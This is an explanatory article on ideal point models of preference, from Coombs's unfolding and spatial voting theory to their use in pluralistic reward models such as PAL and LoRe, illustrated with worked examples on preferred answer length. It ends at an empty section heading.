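# Ideal point models in pluralistic preference learning and reward modeling

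## Preference as closeness to an ideal point

An ideal point model is a mathematical model of preference that places people and their options in the same space. Each person has a position in that space, called their ideal point, and the model assumes that they prefer options closer to it. Psychologists have used such models to study tastes and attitudes since about 1950, and political scientists have used them to study votes. Since 2024, machine learning researchers have also used them to predict which of two AI-written answers a particular user will prefer.

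Suppose one reader asks a chatbot for facts and wants about 150 words, while another is studying the subject and wants about 900. Given a choice between a 100-word answer and a 1,000-word answer, they will choose differently every time. If the developer rates answers with one score for everybody, one reader gets the answer they like less, whichever answer scores higher. More data would not help, because both readers have already reported their preferences accurately, and neither wants an answer of middling length. The score has to depend on the reader, and an ideal point model does this with one number per reader, the length that reader would like best.

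Write *a* for a person's ideal point. That person prefers option *x* to option *y* when

dist(*x*, *a*) < dist(*y*, *a*).

The options' positions are the same for everybody, and only *a* varies from person to person. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, describe the ideal point as a hypothetical perfect item and point out that under this rule, too much of a feature can be as unwelcome as too little. In a vector model, by contrast, more of a feature is always better or always worse for a given person.

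### Unfolding

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop the model during a year at Harvard in 1948–49, according to *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir by his former student and co-author Tversky (1992). He published "Psychological Scaling Without a Unit of Measurement" in 1950. An answer's length can be measured in words, but conservatism and the taste of a vegetable have no such unit. Coombs distrusted methods that assumed a numerical scale from the start, and he wanted to see how much he could learn from people's rankings alone. His method, called unfolding, recovers the positions of people and options from those rankings.

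Suppose four answers to the same question have 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 words. A reader whose ideal length is halfway between two answers is indifferent between them. A reader with a lower ideal prefers the shorter answer, and one with a higher ideal prefers the longer. The four answers make six pairs, whose midpoints at 200, 350, 450, 550, 650 and 800 words divide the range of ideal lengths into seven intervals. Readers whose ideals fall in the same interval rank all four answers the same way. Each time the ideal length passes a midpoint, the two answers in that pair swap places in the ranking.

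| Ideal length in words | Ranking, best first | Pair that has just traded places |
|---|---|---|
| under 200 | A B C D | |
| 200 to 350 | B A C D | A and B |
| 350 to 450 | B C A D | A and C |
| 450 to 550 | C B A D | B and C |
| 550 to 650 | C B D A | A and D |
| 650 to 800 | C D B A | B and D |
| over 800 | D C B A | C and D |

So a reader whose ideal is 400 words ranks the answers B C A D, and one whose ideal is 500 ranks them C B A D. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, but 17 of those rankings cannot occur here. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, give the general count as *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 rankings for *m* options on a line. With ten options, that is 46 out of more than 3.6 million. Because the model rules out so many rankings, it is easy to refute, which is a good reason to take it seriously when the data fit.

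*Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding* (van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1993) explains where the name "unfolding" comes from. If the line is picked up at a person's ideal point so that its two halves hang down together, the options lie along the folded line in order of their distance from that point. This order is the person's ranking. Researchers have only these folded lines, one per person, and must unfold them to recover the original line.

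Suppose the researcher has only the rankings and does not know the lengths of the answers, or even that length matters. The option farthest from any point on a line is at one of the two ends. Only A and D ever come last in the table, so they must be the ends. Any reader who puts A first must therefore rank the options in their order along the line. That ranking is A B C D, which gives the order of the whole line, though not which end is "short".

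The rankings also hold some information about distance. Consider the reader who ranks the answers C B A D. Since C comes before B, this reader's ideal lies above the midpoint of B and C. Since A comes before D, it lies below the midpoint of A and D. Both can be true only if the first midpoint is lower than the second:

(B + C)/2 < (A + D)/2, and therefore B − A < D − C.

Once the order of the line is known, this one ranking shows that the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from C to D. The gaps are 200 and 400 words, so the inference is right, and the reader never had to estimate a length. The ranking B C A D doesn't show which gap is larger, because it can occur in either case.

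This procedure measures the gaps readers perceive, which need not match differences in word count. If readers felt length as a ratio, going from 100 words to 300 would be a tripling and going from 600 to 1,000 less than a doubling, so the gap from A to B would be larger than the gap from C to D. Nobody would then rank the answers C B A D, and some readers would rank them B C D A instead. *A Theory of Data*, a textbook chapter from the Personality Project, raises the same question about family size, namely whether the step from no children to one is as large psychologically as the step from four to five. If someone prefers five children to none but also prefers two to three, the distance from none to two must be greater for them than the distance from three to five.

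Coombs could put some of the gaps between items in order of size but could not say how much larger one gap was than another. Tversky places the resulting scale between a bare ranking and a scale with equal units. People's rankings also seldom all fit one line perfectly, so Van Blokland-Vogelesang searched for the line that contradicts the fewest of the pairwise preferences in those rankings.

### Spatial voting and single-peaked preferences

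Economists and political scientists arrived at the same rule separately. In 1929 Harold Hotelling modelled shops competing for customers along a street, where a nearby shop has the advantage. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), placed parties and voters on a line from left to right. In this spatial voting model, a voter supports the candidate or policy closest to the voter's own position.

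Between those two, in 1948, Duncan Black analysed votes on options that lie along an axis, such as the size of a budget. Black did not need distances, only a weaker condition called single-peakedness, which Kenneth Arrow discovered independently. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) describes it as the first and most famous condition of its kind. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be ordered along a line so that each person's liking rises to a favourite and then falls. A reader who enjoys both 100-word and 1,000-word answers but dislikes everything in between breaks the condition if the answers are ordered by length. The condition matters in voting theory because it prevents majority preferences from forming cycles.

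Preferences that follow the distance rule on a line are always single-peaked, as *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016) notes, but the reverse does not hold. If only the order of the four answers is fixed, eight rankings are single-peaked: the seven in the table and B C D A. With the answers in that order, the distance rule allows C B A D only if the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from C to D, and B C D A only if it is larger. Suppose two readers have these rankings and a third ranks the answers A B C D. A and D each come last for some reader, so they must be the ends of the line, and the third reader's ranking settles the order of the rest. All three readers have single-peaked preferences along that line, but no placement of the four answers on it fits all three under the distance rule. The rule therefore assumes that people agree on how far apart the options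 are, even if they differ about where the best point is.

*The one-dimensional Euclidean domain* (Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger, 2015), which traces the distance rule back to Hotelling, proves that no finite list of forbidden patterns can determine whether a set of rankings meets the stricter requirement. A computer can still check any given set. One algorithm first finds an order in which everybody's preferences are single-peaked, then uses linear programming to look for positions that satisfy all the midpoint inequalities.

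Coombs and George Avrunin derived single-peaked preferences from two principles, "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate", rather than simply assuming them. In the case of answer length, the first few hundred words of explanation help a reader a lot and the next few hundred help less, while the tedium of reading on grows faster and faster. The benefit minus the tedium therefore rises to a peak and then declines. Preferences for money or pain usually have no such peak, since most people simply want more money and less pain.

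The model can also have several dimensions. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared differences along each dimension, and the midpoint between two options becomes a boundary that divides the space in two. Each choice a person makes shows which side of a boundary their ideal point lies on. How well the model describes people can depend on which dimensions are used. Coombs and his wife, the demographer Lolagene Coombs, studied preferences about family composition in many countries. The same families can be described by the numbers of boys and girls or by the number of children and the balance between the sexes, but Tversky reports that the Coombses found that ideal points on the second pair of dimensions described people better.

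### Choices with noise

So far every reader has chosen without error. Real people hesitate and change their minds, above all when two options are about equally good, so modern versions of the model replace the strict rule with a probability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, a paper on reward models for users who differ, write it as

Pr(*x* over *y*) = *h*(dist²(*y*, *a*) − dist²(*x*, *a*)).

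Here *h* is any function that increases from 0 to 1 and is symmetric between the two options, so equal distances give a probability of one half. A common choice is the logistic function, *h*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If length is measured in hundreds of words, a reader whose ideal is 400 words is 1 unit away from answer B and 2 units away from answer C. The difference in squared distance is 4 − 1 = 3, so the reader picks B about 95% of the time. A reader whose ideal is 440 words, close to the midpoint of 450, picks B only about 65% of the time. The sharp borders in the table are now gradual, and how gradual they are depends on the unit, which in practice is estimated from the data.

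Squaring the distance makes the model easier to fit, because the square of *a* cancels out of the difference. It also means that the same gap in distance produces a stronger predicted preference when both answers are further from the reader's ideal. The reader whose ideal is 500 words is 1 unit from C and 2 from B, and 4 units from A and 5 from D. The distances in each pair differ by 1, but the squared distances differ by 3 for C and B and by 9 for A and D. The formula therefore predicts that this reader will almost certainly prefer A to D, even though both are far from the ideal. A reader could easily find both answers hopeless and pick more or less at random instead.

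With a logistic *h*, the formula is a special case of the Bradley-Terry model, a much older and more widely used model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score *s* and sets the probability of choosing *x* over *y* at *h*(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)). The two formulas are identical when the score is minus the squared distance to the ideal point. The ideal point adds a reason for the score to differ from one person to the next.

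### Reward models and the pooling of preferences

The Bradley-Terry model is also the usual basis for reward models, which score an AI system's outputs by how much people are likely to approve of them. Developers show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt and record which they prefer. A neural network turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text or image, and then into a score. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Developers can then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among several answers it writes.

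An embedding is a position in a space, usually one with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an ideal point can be placed in that space just as it can on a line of word counts. Most reward models don't use ideal points. They are pooled, meaning that developers fit one score to everybody's comparisons, as if everyone had the same preference. Chen and colleagues object that such a model assumes a single true ranking of the outputs and treats every departure from it as noise.

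Of the two readers from the beginning, the one who wants 150 words ranks the four answers A B C D, and the one who wants 900 ranks them D C B A. If we pool their choices, every pair splits evenly, so the best-fitting model gives all four answers the same score, as it would for two people who had no preferences and tossed a coin each time. If 70 readers in 100 always choose D over A and the other 30 always choose A, the best fit puts D ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The result is the same if all 100 readers each choose D over A 70% of the time. Giving everyone long answers would be sensible for this second group, but in the first group 30 people would get the answer they like less every time, and the scores can't distinguish the two groups.

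Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *Position* (2024), which sets out a research agenda for this aim, distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that a user can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution of answers in a given population. It argues that current alignment techniques may be fundamentally limited for these purposes, and cites evidence that standard training might even make models' answers match a population's less closely.

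PAL starts by giving each user an ideal point, which is one way to stop treating disagreements between users as error. Chen and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this directly. Nobody knows in advance which measure of distance between texts matches people's sense of similarity, and fitting a separate model to each user would take more comparisons than most users will ever supply.

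## What the distance rule can and cannot express

Multiplying out the squared distance shows how an ideal point model differs from an ordinary score. For an option *x* and an ideal point *a*,

−‖*x* − *a*‖² = −‖*x*‖² + 2⟨*x*, *a*⟩ − ‖*a*‖².

Here ‖*x*‖ is the distance of *x* from the origin, and ⟨*x*, *a*⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The last term depends only on the person, so it adds the same amount to every option's score and never affects that person's ranking. The term −‖*x*‖² depends only on the option. People's rankings therefore differ only because of 2⟨*x*, *a*⟩, which is linear in *x*.

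With length in hundreds of words, and without the last term, the score of an answer is −*x*² + 2*ax*. For the reader whose ideal is 400 words, B scores 15, C 12, A 7 and D −20, which matches the ranking in the table. The shared term, −*x*², penalises length at an increasing rate, and the personal term, 2*ax*, rewards length in proportion to the reader's ideal.

A vector model that uses length alone has only a personal term, *wx*. If *w* is positive, the ranking is D C B A, and if *w* is negative, it is A B C D. The vector model therefore allows two rankings of the four answers, while the distance rule allows seven, including these two in the top and bottom rows of the table. So an ideal point model can produce the same rankings as a vector model if someone's ideal is placed beyond the range of the available options. This placement suits features such as accuracy, which a reader wants more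 of.

A vector model with both length and squared length as features becomes the ideal point model if the weight on squared length is fixed at −1 for every reader and only the weight on length varies. In general, an ideal point model in *d* dimensions is a vector model in *d* + 1 dimensions with one weight fixed. If readers could have any weight on squared length, including a positive one, 12 rankings of the four answers would be possible, five more than the ideal point model allows. One of the extra five is D A C B, the ranking of a reader who prefers very long and very short answers to those in between.

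When all the options lie on a sphere around the zero point, ‖*x*‖² is the same for every option and drops out too, leaving only the linear term. The ideal point model and the vector model then rank the options alike, as Massimino and Davenport point out. This case is common in machine learning. Developers usually compare embeddings by the angle between them, and Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) note in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* that this gives the same order as ordinary distance when all embeddings have the same length. If a developer rescales embeddings to the same length, switching between the two models has no benefit. Both models then peak where the person's direction meets the sphere.

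### Yes-no votes

A similar cancellation happens when legislators vote on a bill. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, give each bill two positions on a line: *ζ* for a yes vote and *ψ* for a no vote. A legislator with ideal point *θ* compares −(*θ* − *ζ*)² with −(*θ* − *ψ*)², plus some noise. The *θ*² cancels, and the probability of a yes is

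*h*(*α* + *βθ*), with *α* = (*ψ*² − *ζ*²)/*σ* and *β* = 2(*ζ* − *ψ*)/*σ*,

where *h* is the logistic function and *σ* sets the amount of noise. Designers of educational tests use the same formula to relate a pupil's ability to the chance of a right answer.

Because the formula is linear in *θ*, support for a bill can only rise or only fall from left to right across the legislators. The formula cannot describe votes on a compromise that the far left rejects for doing too little and the far right rejects for doing too much. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) handles such votes by giving each bill an "aye" position between two "nay" positions.

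Comparisons of AI answers have the same limit. Under the distance rule, everyone who picks a 600-word answer over a 300-word one has an ideal length above 450 words. No single comparison can separate readers whose ideals are in the middle from readers at both extremes, so it takes several comparisons to show that a reader's preferences peak at some length.

### What one reader can want

No ideal point on the line of lengths fits the reader who ranks the answers D A C B, but one in a space with more dimensions might. If we bend the line into a horseshoe, its ends come close together and the reader's ideal point can lie between them. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) takes a similar approach to legislators, comparing the usual straight-line model with one that places them on a circle, where the two extremes can be neighbours.

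The distance rule also assumes that a reader dislikes an answer that is too long exactly as much as one that is too short by the same amount. Suppose a reader likes 400 words best but hates padding, and would rather have 100 words than 600. This reader ranks the answers B, A, C, D. The model can reproduce that ranking only by putting the ideal between 200 and 350 words, so it wrongly predicts that the reader would choose 300 words over 400. Stretching the upper end of the scale would help if all readers felt this way, but it would make the predictions worse for readers who mind missing information more than padding.

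*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that two voters with single-peaked preferences and the same ideal point can disagree about options on opposite sides of it. Under the distance rule, they must agree about everything. This restriction becomes more serious with several dimensions. Suppose two readers both want 400 words at a beginner's level, but one would accept a longer answer to avoid jargon, while the other would accept jargon to save time. They have the same ideal point but need different measures of distance. PAL estimates its measure of distance from data, but uses the same one for all users.

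The distance rule cannot express a reader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it gives each answer a single score for that reader, and A cannot score both higher and lower than C. In the noisy version, a reader may make these three choices by chance, but not as a settled preference. Vector models and the Bradley-Terry model have the same limit.

### The number of dimensions

How much the rule restricts a population's rankings depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose three readers rank three options A B C, B C A and C A B. Each puts a different option last, but on a line only the two end options can come last, so no line fits all three readers, although a plane does. Thorburn and colleagues examined larger versions of this pattern in random rankings. When there are few dimensions compared with the numbers of people and options, almost every collection of random rankings contains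 such a pattern, so no placement of the points can reproduce the whole collection. This result measures how much the model rules out. Real rankings may fit far better, because people's tastes are not random.

With enough dimensions, the model can fit any set of rankings. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved that the rankings of *m* options by *n* people always fit in a space with min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended the result to a family of distances that includes Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences along each axis. In few dimensions, the kind of distance matters. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms* (2022) gives a set of rankings of four candidates that fits the plane with Manhattan distance but not with ordinary straight-line distance.

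For text embeddings, the bigger danger is too much flexibility. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, every possible ranking of 1,001 answers has an ideal point that produces it, unless the answers lie in a special arrangement. Such a model can fit any reader's past choices and still be useless for predicting the next one. Massimino and Davenport proved that, with suitable random pairs, the number of comparisons needed to locate a person's ideal point grows roughly in proportion to both the number of dimensions and the precision required. No fixed set of pairs can do much better, but choosing each new pair based on the person's earlier choices can.

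### Tests on real votes

Political scientists have spent decades asking whether voters follow the distance rule, and for much of that time they had the wrong data. The main rival was the directional model, in which voters want a candidate on their own side of a neutral point, and the further out the better. This is a vector model: the voter's score for a candidate is the product of their two positions. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, wrote both models as special cases of one formula,

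*α* − *β*₁*v*² − *β*₂*c*² + *β*₃(2*vc*),

where *v* is the voter's position and *c* the candidate's. The distance rule requires the three *β*s to be equal and positive, and the directional model requires *β*₁ and *β*₂ to be zero.

Lewis and King fitted the formula to ratings of seven parties in a 1989 Norwegian election survey. On the general left-right scale, *β*₂ was 0.32 and *β*₃ was 0.64, so the shared quadratic penalty was half as strong as the distance rule requires, and *β*₁ was slightly negative. Neither model fitted, although supporters of each had found strong evidence for it in the same survey by making different untested assumptions about what people's answers meant. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, counted more than 50 articles on the dispute, argued that existing data could not settle it, and used experiments instead. In such experiments,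 closeness has mattered more to voters than the alternatives.

*Euclidean Revealed Preferences* (Henry and Mourifié, 2011) gives a way to test the distance rule without knowing voters' ideal points. It uses data on American voters who chose a president, a senator and a member of the House on the same day, and places the candidates in a two-dimensional space based on votes in Congress. In each contest, the line halfway between the two candidates divides the plane. Three such lines cut the plane into seven regions, but three two-way contests allow eight combinations of votes. Under the distance rule, one combination is therefore impossible, whatever the voter's ideal point.

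Henry and Mourifié rejected the model at the 99% level for 2000, 2004 and 2008 because voters too often cast combinations of votes that the model rules out. This held even though they let each voter weigh the two dimensions differently and gave candidates who had never held office the positions most favourable to the model. To fit the votes, they had to add a term for non-ideological qualities such as charisma and competence. The smallest term needed was about a quarter of the average squared distance between a Democrat and a Republican, and it halved between 2000 and 2008.

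This result counts against distance as a complete account of choice, but less so against distance as one part of it. Accuracy is the obvious counterpart of competence in a chatbot's answer. If readers agree about which answers are accurate, an accuracy score can be added to the shared term in the expansion without changing the personal term. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work in which ordinary distance in few dimensions fits political preferences poorly. But when Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models of voting with ranked ballots from real elections, the spatial model fit best.

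### Choices between distant options

Using squared distance is a further assumption, since any function that falls with distance would give the same rankings. The function's shape matters once choices are noisy. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, fitted a mixture of a quadratic curve and a bell-shaped one to votes in the US Congress. The best fit was very nearly bell-shaped for almost all of Congress's history. Unlike a quadratic curve, a bell curve flattens out far from the ideal point.

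Carroll and colleagues imagine a legislator who wants no new fighter planes and must choose between buying 1,000 and buying 998. The quadratic model predicts that the legislator will prefer 998 to 1,000 much more firmly than 58 to 60, while a bell curve predicts near indifference between 998 and 1,000. Changing the curve had little effect on the estimated ideal points, which suggests that the quadratic form is adequate for locating people but poor at predicting how firmly they will choose between options they dislike. Carroll and colleagues also found that legislators at the extremes were generally more sensitive to policy changes than moderates. A model with a single quadratic term shared by everyone cannot represent this difference.

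Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people choose most reliably between options a moderate distance apart. If two options are nearly identical, it is hard to tell which is better, and if they are completely different, there may be no common ground for comparing them. The standard formula instead predicts a more confident choice when the options are further apart, other things being equal. Software that uses the formula to decide what to ask a user will therefore favour the pairs that the user may answer least reliably.

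Their replacement lets the noise grow with the squared distances. If *P* and *Q* are the squared distances from the person to options *p* and *q*, the probability of choosing *p* is

*h*((*Q* − *P*) / (*σ*₀√(*P*² + *Q*²))),

where *σ*₀ sets the amount of noise. Consider again the reader whose ideal is 500 words. The standard formula gives a 95% chance of choosing C over B, which are 300 words apart, and near certainty of choosing A over D, which are 900 words apart. If we set *σ*₀ so that the first figure stays at 95%, the new formula puts the second at about 78%.

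The repair is only partial, because the predicted confidence still rises, though now towards a ceiling, when one option stays close to the reader's ideal and the other moves away. Nadagouda and colleagues offer their claim about human judgment as a premise. The votes in Congress support part of it, since choices became less certain when both options were far from the ideal. But the votes don't test whether people struggle to compare options simply because the options are very different.

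### From ideal points to a group decision

Suppose we know everyone's ideal point exactly but must choose one answer for all of them, as when a developer sets a chatbot's default response length. Five readers want 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,400 words. The mean, 500 words, minimizes the total squared distance from their ideals. But the median, 300 words, is closer to the ideals of three of the five readers, so it would beat the mean in a vote.

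Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences on a line, the median ideal beats every other option in a majority vote. Miller adds that under the distance rule, the majority agrees with the median voter about every pair of options. If the reader who wants 1,400 words asked for 2,900 instead, the mean would rise to 800 and the median would stay at 300, so choosing the mean gives people a reason to exaggerate.

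Taking account of how far each reader is from the chosen length favours the mean only if the distances are squared. The total squared distance is smaller at 500 words than at 300, but the total unsquared distance is smaller at 300, at 1,600 words against 1,800. Squared and unsquared distances produce identical rankings, so we cannot determine from rankings, however many we collect, which total to minimise.

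A pooled reward model builds in a choice of this kind without anyone deciding on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that the usual training objectives implicitly apply a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival it beats in each person's ranking. Suppose the five readers compare answers of 300, 500, 600 and 650 words, and every pair comes up equally often. The 300-word answer beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and gets 9 points, but the 500-word answer gets 10 and wins. If only the 300-word and 500-word answers had been in the data, the 300-word answer would have won. The default would therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to include.

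With two dimensions, majority voting may have no winner. For example, the dimensions could be length and technical difficulty, with three answers on a circle, P at 0°, Q at 120° and R at 240°. Three readers have their ideal points on the same circle.

| Reader's ideal point | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30° | P Q R |
| 150° | Q R P |
| 270° | R P Q |

Two readers out of three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. These are the same three rankings that no line could fit. A developer who held two votes in succession, with the winner of the first facing the remaining answer, could make any of the three answers win by choosing which pair to vote on first. If the first vote is between P and Q, P wins and then loses to R.

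Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that this is the normal situation. Unless the ideal points have a rare kind of symmetry, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in a two-dimensional space to any other. Miller thinks people have made too much of this result. The lines that split the voters in half usually all pass through a fairly small central region, and each vote can move the outcome further from the centre by at most the diameter of the smallest circle that touches all those lines. Reaching an extreme result would therefore take a long and peculiar series of votes, and many realistic procedures end near the middle. They still do not single out one point there, so someone who knows every reader's ideal point must also choose a rule for combining them.

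## How PAL builds a reward model from ideal points

Coombs inferred the distances between options from people's rankings. The developer of a reward model can already compute distances between embeddings, but these may not reflect the differences people care about. A short and a long summary of the same post may have nearly the same embedding because they are about the same thing, even though a reader who cares about length finds them very different. PAL therefore has to learn a measure of distance as well as the ideal points.

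### Learning the distance from choices

Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, showed how to estimate both at once from one person's choices between pairs. Ordinary distance, they object, gives every feature equal importance and doesn't let features interact. Their example is a shopper who likes one material in a $50 shoe and another in a $200 shoe. They replace ordinary distance with a Mahalanobis distance,

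dist²(*x*, *a*) = (*x* − *a*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *a*),

where *M* is a square table of numbers. Those on the diagonal set how much each feature counts, and the rest let features offset or aggravate one another. With length and technical difficulty as the features, for example, an answer that is both too long and too hard can be worse than its two faults taken separately. Using *M* amounts to stretching and rotating the space and then measuring ordinary distance.

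Xu and Davenport tried the method on PhD admissions at Georgia Tech, treating the department as a single person with an ideal applicant. The ideal grade average came out at 4.06 on a scale that ends at 4.0, as expected for a feature the department wants more of. The ideal score on the quantitative entrance test was 162.5, although the maximum is 170 and a department would not object to a perfect score. Many rejected applicants had high test scores and presumably fell short on something the data left out, so a missing feature can put an ideal point in an odd place.

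One person can rarely supply enough comparisons to determine *M*. In *D* dimensions it has *D*(*D* + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 500,500 when *D* is 1,000, and the ideal point adds only 1,000 more unknowns. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, spread this cost over many people by assuming that they all share one *M* and differ only in their ideal points. Each person then has to answer about *D* + *D*²/*N* comparisons, where *N* is the number of people, and with a large enough crowd that is close to *D*. They also made the fitting easier. If *v* = −2*Ma*, the difference between the squared distances of *x* and *y* becomes

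*x*ᵀ*Mx* − *y*ᵀ*My* + *v*ᵀ(*x* − *y*),

in which the unknowns *M* and *v* no longer multiply each other.

Canal and colleagues tested the shared distance on 48 people who had chosen between all pairs of 37 colours. Each colour had three coordinates, for lightness, red against green and blue against yellow, on a scale designed so that equal distances look equally different. A learned distance predicted choices much better than distance on that scale, and it depended mostly on lightness. How different two colours look is therefore a poor measure of how differently people like them. Giving each person a separate *M* predicted choices even better once people had answered many comparisons, which suggests that people differ in how they weigh the features. With fewer than about 20 comparisons each, the shared *M* did slightly better.

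In three dimensions, 20 comparisons are plenty. In 1,000 dimensions, even the reduced requirement of about *D* comparisons per person is more than most chatbot users would tolerate, and Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that it can't be lowered in general. If each person answers *D* comparisons or fewer, nothing can be learned about *M*, even with infinitely many people and even if everyone reports exactly how much better one option is. Each person adds *D* unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, and *D* answers can at most determine those. Any proposed *M* will therefore fit the answers for some set of ideal points.

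The proof assumes that the options have no special arrangement. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption and consider options that lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, as products in different categories might. They learn the distance within each subspace, which takes few comparisons per person, and then combine these distances. PAL instead restricts people's ideal points to mixtures of a few shared ones.

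### PAL-A

The shared points are called prototypes. If there are *K* of them, *p*₁ to *p*_K, a user's ideal point is

*a* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*_K*p*_K,

where the user weights *w* are non-negative and sum to 1. In place of *M*, PAL-A has a neural network *f* that moves points into a new space, where ordinary distance should match people's judgments. The network takes in the prompt *c* together with the output *x*, and it also moves the ideal point. The user's score for the output is

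−‖*f*(*x*; *c*) − *f*(*a*)‖².

Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so their "reward" is really a cost and the lower value wins.

Training starts from random values. Each step draws a batch of comparisons, computes each user's ideal point from their current weights, and measures its distance to the two outputs being compared. It then adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights to make the users' actual choices more probable. The network and the prototypes are fitted to all users' comparisons, while each user's weights are fitted only to that user's choices. In the "Tiny" versions of PAL, *f* is a small two-layer network on top of a language or image model that training leaves unchanged. The "Large" versions train the underlying model too.

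Suppose *f* maps each answer to its length in words, and training has put two prototypes at 200 and 600 words. A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 600 = 320 words, and ranks the four answers in the order B, A, C, D.

For a new user, PAL freezes the network and the prototypes and fits only the weights. With two prototypes, this means finding one number. If the new user picks the 100-word answer over the 600-word one, their ideal is below the 350-word midpoint, so their weight on the second prototype is below 0.375. We would learn nothing from a choice of 300 words over 100, because every mixture of these prototypes is already on the 300-word side of the midpoint. For users who have answered no questions, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the users seen in training.

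PAL cannot represent the ideal of a reader who wants 1,000 words. The closest it can get is 600 words, with all the weight on the second prototype, so it wrongly predicts that this reader will choose both B and C over D. Further comparisons cannot correct the mistake while the prototypes stay frozen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users outside the region the prototypes enclose, and they leave updating the prototypes to future work. If many of the original users had wanted 1,000 words, training would probably have moved a prototype towards that length, so the people most at risk of wrong predictions are those unlike anyone in the training data.

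### PAL-B and low-rank rewards

PAL-A gives each user one ideal point for all prompts. Few people want the same length of answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" and "How does photosynthesis work?", so *f* would have to learn to put a one-line answer to the first question and a 600-word answer to the second in about the same place. PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt instead. Each prototype is now a function *g*_k that turns a prompt into a point, and the user's ideal for prompt *c* is

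*z*(*c*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*c*) + … + *w*_K*g*_K(*c*).

The score is the inner product ⟨*f*(*x*), *z*(*c*)⟩, again with the sign set so that higher is better. The user's weights are the same for every prompt, so the model can fit someone who likes short answers about code and longer ones about history only if some mixture of the prototypes changes in the same way between the two subjects.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, a competing method, point out that PAL-B is a special case of low-rank reward modelling. Writing out the inner product shows why:

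⟨*f*(*x*), *z*(*c*)⟩ = *w*₁⟨*f*(*x*), *g*₁(*c*)⟩ + … + *w*_K⟨*f*(*x*), *g*_K(*c*)⟩.

Each term is a weight times a reward that is the same for all users. The idea comes from recommender systems. Suppose a table has a row for every user and a column for every answer. If each row is a mixture of the same *K* rows, the table has rank at most *K*, and a few entries in a row can be enough to predict the rest. In LoRe, the *K* shared rewards can be any functions of the prompt and answer, while in PAL-B each must be an inner product between a point for the prompt and a point for the answer.

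PAL-B still ranks options as an ideal point model does, because its network *f* puts every output on a sphere of radius 1, where inner products and distances give the same ranking. Only the length of *z* is new. The prototypes' points have length 1, and mixing points that face different ways produces a shorter one. An equal mixture of two points at right angles has length 0.71, which shrinks all the differences in score and makes the predicted choices less certain. If the two points are directly opposite each other, the mixture has length zero, and the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. In PAL-A, by contrast, a user halfway between 200 and 600 words has an ideal of 400 and can strongly prefer that length.

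PAL-A can also be a weighted sum of *K* shared rewards, provided *f* is linear. In that case *f*(*a*) is the same mixture of the points *f*(*p*_k) as *a* is of the prototypes, and because the weights sum to 1,

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)‖² = Σ *w*_k‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*p*_k)‖² − Σ *w*_k‖*f*(*p*_k) − *f*(*a*)‖².

The last sum doesn't involve *x*, so it has no effect on the user's choices. The remaining term is a weighted sum of squared distances to the prototypes, and those distances are the same for every user. For the user whose ideal is 320 words, the squared distances from the ideal to B and C are 0.04 and 7.84, with length measured in hundreds of words. The weighted sums are 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 for B and 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 0 = 11.2 for C. The difference between B and C is 7.8 under both calculations.

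A weighted sum with non-negative weights can never reverse a preference that all its parts share. Prototypes of 200 and 600 words both favour C over D, so no such sum of them can favour D for the reader who wants 1,000 words. The same limit applies to PAL-B and to LoRe, which also requires weights that sum to 1. It need not apply to PAL-A with a two-layer network, because *f* is then nonlinear and *f*(*a*) can lie outside the region that the points *f*(*p*_k) enclose.

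### How many comparisons PAL needs

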